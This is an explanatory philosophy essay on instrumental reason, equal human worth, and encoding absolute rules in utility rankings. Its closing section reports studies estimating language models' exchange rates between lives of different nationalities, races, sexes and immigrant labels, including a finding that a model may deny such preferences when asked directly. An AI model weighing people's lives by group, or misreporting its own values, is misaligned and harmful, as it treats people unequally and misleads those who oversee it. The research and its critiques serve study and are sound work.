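On the narrow version, the landlord can draw his conclusion. The wide one requires only that his goals and his means fit together, and he can achieve that in more than one way. He can turn Ruritanians away, stop aiming at the highest possible rent, or, as Finlay mentions in describing this reply, change the facts so that turning them away no longer serves his goal, for instance by asking all his tenants for a guarantor. Rationality in this sense doesn't determine which he should choose. If one option would wrong somebody, he has a reason to choose another.

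Mark Schroeder objected that the wide version treats these ways out too evenly. A student who gives up her goal of passing an exam because revision is boring has made her goals and means fit, but most of us wouldn't call her rational. Schroeder thinks wanting something gives a person a reason to take the means, though other reasons may outweigh it. This would give the landlord slightly more justification than Broome's view does. If turning Anton away raises the expected rent by $360, that increase is a reason to do it. But the landlord would still have to weigh it against the harm to Anton, and he can't use his goal to do that, because it doesn't include Anton's interests.

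In *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, Finlay applies the end-relational theory to these problems. In his view, an "ought" resembles a conditional probability, which we can't simply detach from its condition. Rain may be 90 per cent likely given dark clouds, but when dark clouds appear, it doesn't follow that rain is 90 per cent likely given everything we know, since the barometer may be high. Similarly, the fact that the landlord has his goal doesn't imply that he ought to turn Anton away for the sake of everything that matters.

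In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that the rule "take the means to your ends" depends on a further standard for the ends themselves. A rule has to be something a person could break. Suppose the landlord claims to want only rent, then turns away a Ruritanian who offers more. If his end is whatever he actually pursues, we can always conclude that he wanted Freedonian tenants more than money, and so he hasn't broken the rule. He has made a mistake only if he was committed to the rent, which for Korsgaard means that he took it to be worth pursuing. So a man who says he is only being rational already relies on some standard for ends, and Anton may ask whether his end meets it.

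Humeans can reply that the landlord wrote his goal down, told his accountant about it and arranged his life around it. That seems enough to show what he intended, and so that he failed to carry it out, whether or not the goal was worth having. But even if this reply succeeds, it shows only that he can fail by his own standards. Korsgaard herself argues, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), that anyone who values their own ends must value their own humanity, and so other people's humanity too. Many critics accept the first step but doubt the second, which draws on Kant's idea of a dignity that has no price.

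### Mistaken ends

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and most of them believe that some ends are mistaken. Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time or pain, and his preferences are consistent. Yet something seems wrong with them, and a Humean has trouble explaining what.

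The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a related point about belief. Someone could expect the future to be unlike the past, update on evidence without any mistake in arithmetic, and still reach absurd conclusions. If we call that person unreasonable, we already accept standards of reason beyond consistency, so it is less strange to suppose that such standards apply to goals too. An opponent may reply that Chappell has built his own values into the word "reasonable". Chappell thinks that every theory has to stop giving justifications at some point, and that this point is as good as any.

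If there are moral truths to find, realists need to explain why people disagree about them so much. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, distinguishes several arguments from disagreement. He finds that some clearly fail and others pose a challenge, but that we have no reason to think realists can't meet it.

If the realists are right, the landlord's goal could be mistaken. Money is useful, so wanting rent isn't a mistake in the way that ignoring Tuesdays is. His mistake is more likely to be caring about nothing else, so that he values $20 for himself above a family's home. He could claim that his goal is correct, but he would have to argue for that. Having the goal isn't evidence that it's correct, just as holding a belief doesn't make it more likely to be true.

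### The pebble-sorters

Two agents might have goals so different that neither could see any point in the other's. Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species whose members agree that nothing matters more than sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, but can't say what makes a size correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. A great leader once built a heap of 91, and later generations scattered it. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher exhibited a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

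The reader can work out the rule that the pebble-sorters can't, which is that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. So the pebble-sorters can be wrong by their own standard, and they can make progress. When two of them argue about 1,957, they are arguing about the same question, whether it is prime.

Yudkowsky was writing about artificial intelligence. The pebble-sorters in his story are about to build thinking machines, and they trust that any sufficiently clever machine will immediately see that heaps of 8 are wrong. He meant this to look as naive as expecting every superintelligence to discover human morality. A clever machine would probably soon notice that its makers wanted primes, as one reader objected, but knowing which heaps they call correct wouldn't make it want to build them.

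In later essays, Yudkowsky concluded that a pebble-sorter who scatters a heap of 91 and a human who feeds a hungry child aren't answering the same question. The human does what is right, and the pebble-sorter does what is "p-right", which is a different property. Both could agree on all the facts, including that feeding children is right and that it isn't p-right unless it gets pebbles sorted. They might still fight over the pebbles, but they would have nothing left to disagree about.

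Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. In his view, "right" refers to particular things, such as the happiness and freedom of conscious beings, and not to whatever the speaker's species happens to value. So torture would still be wrong if a drug made everyone approve of it.

The usual objection is that this makes "right" parochial. A pebble-sorter could say everything about pebble-sorters that Yudkowsky says about human beings, by adding a "p" to each moral word. Pebble-sorters think they are p-better than us, just as he thinks human beings are better than them. People who want morality to settle conflicts between creatures with different interests will feel that he has named the two sides without settling the conflict.

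The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* discusses whether people who disagree morally have conflicting beliefs or clashing attitudes such as desires. If a clash of attitudes is enough for disagreement, we do disagree with the pebble-sorters about what to do with a planet full of pebbles. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons supports a similar conclusion. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth whose people use the word "right" much as we do, to guide and criticise conduct, though their use of it follows different features of acts. Most readers feel that we and they would be disagreeing about what is right, not just using the same word with different meanings. Philosophers usually direct this case against moral naturalists, who identify moral facts with natural ones. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, take up the challenge from the naturalists'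 side. The pebble-sorters are an easier case for Yudkowsky than the twins, because a passion for prime numbers hardly looks like a morality.

The landlord could try to use the parable himself by saying that turning Anton away is "l-right", where l-right acts are those that raise his rent, so he and Anton have nothing to argue about. He may define the word as he likes, but Anton asked whether it was right to turn him away, and calling it l-right doesn't answer his question. The landlord has also given up his original claim, since Anton has no reason to be ashamed of being l-bad.

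Yudkowsky warned against treating other people in this way. He thought that human beings could usually agree if they knew the same facts and had heard the same arguments, and that "we have nothing to argue about" is an extreme thing to say to another person. He suggested that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. How many people this covers is an empirical question that nobody has tested. But the landlord probably cares about others already. If a Freedonian bank refused him a loan because landlords of his nationality default slightly more often, he would want the bank to look at his own accounts, and would think it unfair if it didn't.

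## Can a person be worth less, and not merely less useful?

The landlord's rent book supported only the conclusion that Ruritanians, as a group, were slightly less useful to him than Freedonians. When Anton objects to being called worth less, he means that a person's worth differs from their usefulness, and that his worth is the same as anyone else's. He isn't claiming to pay more reliably than the records suggest. The difference between worth and usefulness is fairly easy to explain, but philosophers have had much more trouble showing that everyone's worth is equal.

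### Price and dignity, merit and worth

Kant held in the *Groundwork* that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it. Skill and hard work have a market price because people need them, and wit has what he called a fancy price because people enjoy it. Whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

The flood agency's figure of 1.2 for the second nurse is a price in this sense. If an equally skilled nurse took her seat, the agency would expect the same number of survivors, so it would lose nothing it was counting. But the nurse left on the roof would lose her life, and her replacement's survival wouldn't make up for her loss.

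Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status and not a kind of value. If it were a quantity to be maximised, two people would have twice as much of it as one, and anyone who cared about it would have a reason to kill one person to save two. Kant tells us to test our maxims, the principles we act on, by asking whether everyone could act on them. On Bader's account, a person's humanity is what makes them one of the "everyone". The right to vote is a similar status. It makes someone one of the people whose votes count, but the right itself isn't worth any number of votes.

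Gregory Vlastos drew a related distinction in *Justice and Equality* (1962). He used "merit" for every quality or achievement by which we can grade people, including skill, courage and usefulness, and "worth" for the value a person has apart from merit. He imagined a New Yorker who gets a convincing death threat from professional killers. The police may spend a hundred times as much on guarding this man for a few weeks as they spend on an ordinary citizen, without first checking whether he is talented or kind. The extra money only brings his safety up to everyone else's. A visitor from a society that ranked people by merit in everything would find this baffling. Vlastos compared our attitude to a parent's love, which we would doubt if it rose and fell with the child's school reports.

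This distinction still allows us to grade people. The agency can turn down a poor pilot, and a hospital can give masks to nurses first, without judging anyone's worth. But the distinction alone doesn't refute a critic who agrees that worth isn't merit but thinks some people have less worth too. Vlastos replied that one person's well-being and freedom are as valuable as another's, which is close to what the critic denies.

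### What could make everyone equal?

Bernard Williams pointed out in *The Idea of Equality* (1962) that "all people are equal" is plainly false if it means that they are equally strong, clever or good, and true but seemingly too obvious to settle anything if it means only that they are all equally people.

Williams thought that even the obvious version was a useful reminder, because people who mistreat a group often behave as though its members didn't feel pain or affection, or didn't mind being humiliated. He also noticed that racists seldom cite skin colour alone. They usually add a theory about intelligence or character, which other people can test. He asked us to look at people from a human point of view as well as a technical one. A man who spent his life on a machine that could never work is, technically, just a failed inventor. From the human point of view, we can also try to understand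 what it was like to be him and to want the machine to work. This explains why the inventor deserves our attention even though he was no use to anyone, but not why he deserves as much of it as everyone else.

John Rawls offered a more exact answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, since a point has it by falling anywhere within a certain range. He thought that people are owed justice because they can form a view of what is good for them and can develop a sense of justice. Some people have more of these capacities than others, but having at least the minimum is also a range property, so in his view everyone who has it has an equal claim to justice.

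Suppose we could score these capacities from 0 to 100 and the minimum were 20. Someone who scored 95 would have the same full standing as someone who scored 21, but someone who scored 19 would not have it on this basis. Richard Arneson objected to this in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (1999). If a capacity matters enough to give people their standing, he asked, why doesn't having more of it give them more standing?

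Jeff McMahan added two problems in *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008). Most people who believe in human equality also believe that humans have a higher standing than animals, usually because of our mental capacities. They need to find a morally important difference between all humans and all animals. They also need to explain how all humans can be equal when some, because of severe cognitive disabilities, have capacities no greater than those of certain animals. If the minimum mental capacity required for equal standing is low enough to include every human, it probably includes some animals too.

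Jeremy Waldron defends range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017). Being in Scotland is one such property. Gretna lies just over the border from England and Stirling is far inside Scotland, but Gretna is no less in Scotland than Stirling is. We know why being inside the border matters and the distance from it doesn't, because Scots law applies in full up to the border. Waldron accepts that a defender of human equality needs a similar explanation. In an earlier book, he found one in John Locke, who thought that anyone able to reason abstractly could work out that God exists and has given them duties. Cleverer people could do this faster, but they had no greater share in God's purposes. Waldron suspected it would be hard to replace this argument with a secular one. To include infants and people with profound disabilities, he considers a whole human life, in which capacities may develop,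 fail or never arrive because of misfortune.

Ian Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) suggests a secular reason to ignore the differences above the minimum. He argues that respecting people as agents sometimes means declining to measure how well they reason. A flood agency has to assess the skill of applicants who want to steer its boats, but it has no such reason to grade the people waiting on a roof. Carter's argument is a better explanation of why officials shouldn't measure these differences than of why the differences wouldn't matter if somebody knew them.

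The philosopher Kirby argues that we should ask what grounds people's equality, meaning what makes them equal, instead of whether worth supervenes on capacities. Worth supervenes on capacities if people can't differ in worth without also differing in some capacity. If everyone's worth is 1, this is true only because nobody differs in worth at all, so it explains nothing. Kirby also thinks that defenders of the threshold approach have confused two kinds of all-or-nothing property, both defined in terms of a property that comes in degrees.

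Defenders of equal worth therefore still have to explain why the minimum lies where it does, why differences above it don't affect worth, and what protects human beings who fall below it. No explanation so far has satisfied most people in the debate.

The doubters also have to defend their view. If they think standing rises with some capacity, they have to say which capacity, and whether murdering a dull person would be less wrong than murdering a brilliant one. Few of them want to accept that it would. They could instead say that nobody has any special standing, but then Anton's standing is no lower than the landlord's.

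Even if the doubters are right, that doesn't justify ranking people by usefulness. How well people reason doesn't determine how useful they are, since a hermit may reason superbly and help no one, while a porter who reasons poorly keeps a hospital running. Being unable to explain why every citizen should have one vote would likewise be no reason to give carpenters half a vote.

### Are people containers for welfare?

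Rawls argued that utilitarians overlook individual people even though they give everyone's welfare equal weight. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, adding up everyone's gains and losses as though they belonged to one person. But if Ann has the pain and Bob gets the relief, Ann isn't compensated. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," Rawls wrote. He would have had the same complaint about David Pearce, who thought that a slaveholder should treat her slaves' wishes much as she treats those of her own future self.

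The philosopher Tom Regan put the charge more vividly in the 1980s. He said that utilitarians see a person as a cup and care only about the sweet or bitter liquid in it. He gave the example of his Aunt Bea, who is old, inactive and cranky, though not ill, and has a good deal of money. If she died now, her nephew would inherit it and give a large sum to a children's hospital. If he could kill her without anyone finding out, the children would gain far more welfare than she would lose, so Regan thought that a utilitarian would have to approve. Regan himself believed that every creature whose life can go well or badly for it has inherent value. Like Rawls, he thought this was all or nothing, so a cranky aunt has as much inherent value as a saint.

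In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Chappell defends utilitarianism against this objection. He thinks the strongest version is that utilitarians treat each person's interests as an interchangeable means to total welfare. He imagines a consequentialist called Connie who can save only one of two people. Since the total will be the same whichever she saves, she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie, but he denies that a utilitarian has to be like her. A better utilitarian has a separate desire for each person's welfare, for that person's own sake. She may be unable to choose between the two because she badly wants to save both. Chappell calls this token-pluralistic utilitarianism, because it treats each individual's welfare as a distinct good.

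Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that Seth Lazar found Connie hard to believe in. Lazar objected that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and the parts only as a means. But a builder who wants a wall can care about each brick only as part of it, and won't mind if someone swaps one brick for another, even though the wall consists of nothing but bricks. Connie's attitude therefore seems at least possible, and Chappell can reasonably say that a good utilitarian should avoid it.

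In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only views that add up harms fully respect the separateness of persons. If five people are tortured to death, each of them gives us a separate reason to wish it hadn't happened, so it is five times as bad as the torture of one. Anyone who thinks it is less than five times as bad seems to be overlooking some of the victims.

This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians don't care about individuals, but it does not guarantee Aunt Bea's safety. Chappell's utilitarian wants her to live, for her own sake, and wants the same for each child in the hospital. If the children's claims together outweigh hers, and killing her would have no other bad effects, the utilitarian will kill her, while sincerely regretting her death. Rawls's complaint about compensation still applies, because the children's recovery does nothing for Aunt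 Bea.

Connie and Chappell's utilitarian also have the same utility function, the sum of everyone's welfare. They make the same choices and differ only in how they feel about them, so nobody could tell from the function whose it was. Aunt Bea will be safe only if something in the ranking of outcomes changes.

### Writing protection into a ranking

Suppose we want an agent with a utility function to obey the rule "never sacrifice someone because they are of little use". Sacrificing someone here means taking away life or safety they already have, as the nephew would. Giving the last seat in a boat to somebody else doesn't count.

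We would have to consequentialise the rule, as the Footian Procedure does, by building it into the ranking of outcomes. The obvious first step is to count every sacrifice as a very bad outcome. Robert Nozick called the result a "utilitarianism of rights" and pointed out that people usually mean something else by a right. If killing Aunt Bea would stop two other nephews from killing their aunts, killing her ranks higher than sparing her, because one sacrifice is less bad than two.

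To avoid this, each agent needs a different ranking. The nephew's ranking must place last any outcome in which *he* sacrifices someone, whatever the other nephews do. It must also vary with time, because otherwise he should kill one aunt today if that were the only way to stop himself from killing two tomorrow. As *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains, once rankings can vary with agent and time, an absolute rule against lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

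### How large should the penalty be?

An infinite penalty is only one option, and it works best if the agent always knows what its acts will lead to. If the agent is uncertain, acts with a tiny risk of breaking the rule pose a long-standing problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also raises.

To compare the penalties, suppose the flood agency can either send out a boat with one of three helmsmen or leave it in the harbour and save nobody. It suspects each helmsman, to a different degree, of being willing to throw the least useful passenger overboard to make room for a nurse. Since the helmsman works for the agency, the agency would count this as its own act.

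| | First helmsman | Second helmsman | Third helmsman | No boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Chance of a sacrifice | 20% | 1% | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 20 | 8 | 9.8 | about 9 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 500 | −88 | 5 | about 9 | 0 |
| Score with an infinite penalty | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |
| Lexical score | (−0.2, 12) | (−0.01, 10) | (−0.000001, 9) | (0, 0) |

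With a finite penalty, the agency multiplies the penalty by the chance of a sacrifice and subtracts the result from the expected number of survivors. If the penalty is 20, it chooses the second helmsman. If the penalty is 500, it gives up one expected survivor and chooses the third. Both choices are reasonable, and the agency can still rescue people. But the rule is no longer absolute, because with a penalty of 500 the agency would throw a passenger overboard itself to save 501 other people. Some philosophers think moral rules should work this way, since it seems fanatical to keep one even if a city will burn. Others would say that the agency is now willing to trade the passenger's life for enough other lives.

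An infinite penalty restores the "never", but it also makes any chance of murder infinitely bad. All three helmsmen score minus infinity, so the agency leaves the boat in the harbour and everyone on the roofs drowns. If somebody orders the agency to send a boat, the helmsman with a 20 per cent chance of murdering a passenger ties with the one whose chance is one in a million. Smith shows the same problem in *How to Model Lexical Priority* with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. The doctor clearly ought to use the safest drug, but an infinite penalty for a death makes all three equally acceptable.

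A lexical penalty removes the tie. The agency gives each option two scores and compares the second only if the first scores are equal. The first score is minus the chance of a sacrifice, and the second is the expected number of survivors. The third helmsman now ranks above the second, and the second above the first, as they should. But keeping the boat in the harbour still ranks above all of them, because its chance of a sacrifice is zero. A person who gave avoiding deaths this kind of priority over relieving headaches couldn't take a short drive to buy a friend painkillers, because there is always some chance of a fatal accident.

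Smith's remedy is to let the agency ignore risks below some threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the third helmsman's score becomes (0, 9) and he gets the job. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a problem with thresholds. Suppose the agency sends the third helmsman out 20 times in a season. The risk of each trip, one in a million, is below the threshold, but the risk of the whole season, about 2 in 100,000, is above it. So the agency may approve each trip considered alone, but not all 20 together. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal courts that must never knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that requires absolute certainty can't convict anybody. If it requires less, each conviction may be acceptable, but the court system as a whole is virtually certain to punish some innocent people.

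The result can also depend on how finely the agency describes what might happen. In another of Smith's examples, one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned, and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing over the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore, but so is the chance of handing over any other particular pill. Someone who listed the pills one by one and ignored every outcome below the threshold would have nothing left to consider. Smith proposes measuring these risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of by its probability.

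The rule about usefulness is partly about the agent's reasons, but applying it can still mean deciding how much risk to accept. Someone might object that the agency knows why it is putting a person overboard, even if it doesn't know what the river will do. Huemer considers a similar defence of the view that it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally. He replies that we can't be completely certain of our own intentions, and that even if we could, we might be unsure of other relevant facts. Suppose an official wants to push a man out of the boat because the man can't help anyone, but the man is so cold and still that he may already be dead. The official knows his own reason but doesn't know whether the man is alive, so he still has to decide how small that chance must be before the rule allows him to push.

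Ordinary, finite numbers can also express an absolute rule. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. In one version, which Smith describes, the first person rescued counts as 1, the next as ½, the next as ¼, and so on. However many people the agency rescues, the total never reaches 2, so a penalty of 2 is enough to forbid any certain sacrifice. With a penalty of 2,000, no number of rescues could justify more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a sacrifice. But under this method the tenth person rescued counts only 1/512 as much as the first. An agency that adopted the rule because it believed in equal worth would have to give each person it rescued less weight than the one before.

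### What a ranking can't express

Like other rules that always take priority, infinite and lexical penalties violate Continuity, so neither gives the agency a utility function in the strict sense. Brown's conditions on a single ranking also cause problems, starting with the requirement that everyone get the same verdict on the same options.

Suppose the lowland and highland districts each have a flood agency, and both agencies accept the rule against sacrifice. In one possible world, only the lowland agency sacrifices someone, and in another, only the highland agency does. Under the rule, each agency must choose the world in which it sacrifices no one itself, but no single ranking of worlds could require both choices.

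Brown considers ranking positions within worlds instead, such as being the lowland agency in the world where it breaks the rule. Both agencies could then be said to pursue the same thing, as two runners both want to win. But no choice depends on comparing one agency's position with the other's, so many different rankings fit the rule equally well. Brown concludes that such a rule gives each agent something different to maximise, and that there is no single "good" for everyone to maximise.

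This is a serious problem for the claim that every moral theory is really about maximising the good. It matters less to an agent that wants to follow the rule, because a utility function only has to represent one agent. Letting the ranking vary with time is a bigger problem, because the agency would then have different utility functions on Monday and Tuesday, and much of the point of fixing a goal beforehand was to keep officials from changing it between decisions.

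Brown's condition that some option must always be permissible rules out moral dilemmas, meaning situations in which every option is wrong. If the agency had a second absolute rule, against abandoning anyone it has promised to collect, and a storm forced it to break one of the two, whatever it did would be wrong. But when an agent has finitely many options, a complete ranking puts at least one of them at the top, and so permits it. Infinite penalties for breaking either rule don't create a dilemma, since the options then tie and the agency may choose either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would represent dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which every option comes below another, but no utility function can represent a circle. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts it in consequentialism's favour that it rules them out.

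Even a ranking that gives the right answers may give them for the wrong reasons. In a case discussed by Christopher Howard, gangsters will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. A ranking tailored to you can forbid the killing by putting your own clean hands above the five lives. Howard objects that this makes your refusal self-indulgent, when the real reason is the person you would be killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the consequentialiser's answer, which goes like this:

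1. The sixth stranger is a person, who is owed respect and isn't a mere tool for saving others.
2. So you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't treat the stranger as one.
3. So that outcome ranks higher for you.
4. So it would be wrong to kill the stranger.

This seems a fair answer to Howard, but its moral conclusion comes entirely from the first step, before there is any ranking. Somebody who thought useless people weren't owed respect could start from that premise instead and construct an equally tidy ranking that let the nephew kill Aunt Bea.

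Insisting on Kant's vocabulary wouldn't help her either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse of consequentialising, called Kantianising. It starts with the principle that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity, then assumes that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The resulting theory is stated in terms of respect, but its verdicts are always the same as utilitarianism's.

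So an official can't excuse throwing the least useful passenger overboard by saying that equal standing has no place in a utility function. A penalty of 500 would have protected the passenger in every case the official was likely to face, and his preferences would still have satisfied all four axioms. The passenger's friends can't claim that rationality required the penalty either, since the axioms also allow a penalty of zero. To defend it, they would have to argue that a person isn't something others may use up, and that this is as true of the passenger as of a nurse.

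## Do language models rank groups of people, and what do the measured rankings show?

The flood agency's officials chose their own weights, so anyone could ask them why a carpenter counted for half. Since 2025, researchers have also estimated utility functions for language models, the programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. As far as anyone knows, no programmer decided how much an American or a Nigerian should count in these models. Yet when researchers make a model choose between saving people of different nationalities, its answers often form a consistent ranking.

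### From single letters to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues published the best-known method in February 2025. It has four steps:

1. The researchers describe two outcomes, such as two groups of people being saved from a fatal illness, and ask the model which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
2. They ask again several times, swapping the order of the options, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.
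3. They fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats each outcome's utility as varying from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a number.
4. They vary the number of lives, N, and fit a curve to the average utilities for each group: U(N) = a ln N + b.

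In the last formula, b is the utility of saving one member of the group, because ln 1 is 0. The coefficient a measures how strongly utility changes with the number of lives. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10.

Suppose two groups, i and j, have the same a. Saving Nᵢ people from one and Nⱼ from the other gives equal utility when

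a ln Nᵢ + bᵢ = a ln Nⱼ + bⱼ

Rearranging gives ln(Nᵢ / Nⱼ) = (bⱼ − bᵢ) / a, and so

Nᵢ / Nⱼ = exp((bⱼ − bᵢ) / a)

This is the exchange rate, the number of lives in group i that the model treats as equal to one life in group j. If a is 0.1 and group j's b is 0.23 higher than group i's, the exponent is 2.3 and the rate is about 10 to 1. The rate depends only on a ratio of utility differences, so it is the same on every utility scale.

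If a differs between two groups, their exchange rate depends on how many lives are compared. If group j's a is 0.12 and group i's is still 0.1, one life in group j equals about 10 in group i, but ten lives in group j equal about 158 in group i. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one exchange rate for each pair of groups.

### Ten Americans for one Japanese person

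The method gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Nigerians ranked highest, followed by people from Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, with Americans last. This is close to the countries' order from poorest to richest, so it roughly reverses the climate economists' 1995 figures. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

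"Ten to one" sounds like a strong opinion about Americans, but the rate depends on a as well as on the gap between the groups. To see how much, suppose the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. A gap of 0.23 then means that the model saves one member of the favoured group over one member of the other 59 per cent of the time. We can keep that preference fixed and change only how the model responds to numbers:

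| a | How often it saves ten people over one from the same group | Exchange rate between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.3 to 1 |

The preference between the groups is equally slight in every row. The exchange rate is so high in the top row because the model's choices hardly depend on how many people it saves. A rate of 10 to 1 still correctly describes such a model's choices, since it would treat ten lives in one group like one life in the other. But a developer who wanted to correct the model might do more good by making it more sensitive to the number of people saved than by changing what it has learned about Americans.

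The exponential can also produce figures too extreme to take literally. When Mazeika and colleagues compared the well-being of particular individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years, one exchange rate came to 6.4 × 10²¹, which is more than a million times the total number of years that all people have ever lived.

### Two names for the same people

In October 2025 a blogger who writes as Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness at an eighth of saving a black person and an eighteenth of saving a South Asian. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but white people at a twentieth of the others. Most of the models also favoured women over men, GPT-5 Mini by more than four to one. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, valued people roughly equally across both race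 and sex. Arctotherium thought xAI must have done this deliberately and asked it to publish its method.

The value the models placed on immigrants' lives depended on how the immigrants were described. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the categories in that comparison, valuing their lives at more than 40 times those of native-born Americans and about 7,000 times those of agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. "Illegal aliens" came second from the bottom, although the model would still rather save one of them than 100 ICE agents. If these rates are constant, the life of one "undocumented immigrant" counted for between 40 and 70 lives of "illegal aliens". For GPT-5, the corresponding figure was about 11.

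Yet the two phrases usually refer to the same people. A man who has overstayed his visa in Texas is both an undocumented immigrant and, to those who use the term, an illegal alien. If the exchange rates measured the value the model places on people's lives, it would value this man's life at least 40 times as much under one phrase as under the other, even though the choice of phrase doesn't change who survives.

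Someone could defend the model by saying that the words carry information. "Illegal alien" may suggest that the person has committed other crimes, or that whoever wrote the question dislikes immigrants. In that case, the model is responding to something besides immigration status, and a researcher would have to find out what. Or the phrase may appear in more hostile contexts in the model's training data. Either way, there is no single answer to how much Claude Haiku 4.5 values these immigrants.

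This doesn't automatically discredit the rankings of nationalities, because "people from Japan" has no equally loaded synonym. A researcher could easily test them by asking about "Americans", "US citizens" and "people who live in the United States", and checking whether the exchange rates between these descriptions are close to 1.

### What was the model asked?

The original question presents two options as "observations about the state of the world", and the model chooses which implied state it would prefer. We can read this as a choice about which group to save or about which news would be better to hear. Under the second reading, a person who gave everyone equal weight could still choose by nationality. For example, news that patients in a poor country have recovered from a usually fatal illness might suggest that its hospitals are improving, which would be good for many other people.

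So the ranking could be derived or stipulated, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. To find out, researchers would have to specify that every survivor gains the same number of healthy years and affects nobody else. The outcomes specify that the people would otherwise die, but not how many healthy years they would gain or how they would affect others.

Mazeika and colleagues concede part of this objection in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025. Their questions don't set a shared baseline, so each model may use a different one. If a model's baseline already included a cure for cancer, for example, it might assign little utility to news of a cure. They raise this as a problem for comparing models, and report that they found little distortion in practice. But a missing baseline can also affect comparisons within a model, if its assumptions about Nigeria and the United States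 differ.

One critic reran the questions with several framings and argued that the original results depended on how the researchers had asked them. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report similar checks. They translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. They also varied the phrasing, for example by asking "Which of these choices would you select?" The resulting utilities correlated strongly with each other.

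These checks make it unlikely that the utilities are random noise, but an exchange rate can change a lot even when the correlation across all outcomes is strong. The outcomes range from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and differences that large dominate the correlation. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and rewording the question shifts each of them at random, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.99. But the gap between two groups would typically shift by 0.23, and with a at 0.1 that changes the exchange rate by a factor of ten. The rewordings mentioned above also don't show whether the model is choosing whom to save or which news to hear.

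Another dispute concerns the letters that label the options. When a choice is close, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the options are. A critic suggested treating an option's position as part of the outcome. We could then calculate how many lives a model would sacrifice to have its choice listed first. That would be an absurd thing to value, so the result might make us doubt the other exchange rates as well.

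Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model that is indifferent between two options picks the same letter each time it has to choose. GPT-4o always answers "A" when the options are $3,000 and a car, whichever is listed first, but not when the sum is $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders records its answers at $3,000 as an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict its other choices better. This seems a good reply to the objection about letters, but it also suggests that GPT-4o may be indifferent across a range of prices, in which case a single exchange rate is more precise than the model's choices.

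### When the model reasons before it answers

A model that may reply with only one letter can't write out its reasoning first. In an online discussion of the paper, Mantas Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that he and his colleagues would soon add results showing this. He suggested thinking of the answers without and with reasoning as "system 1" and "system 2" values, psychologists' terms for quick intuition and slower deliberation. He gave no figures, and reasoning isn't among the five kinds of variation listed in the conference version's robustness checks.

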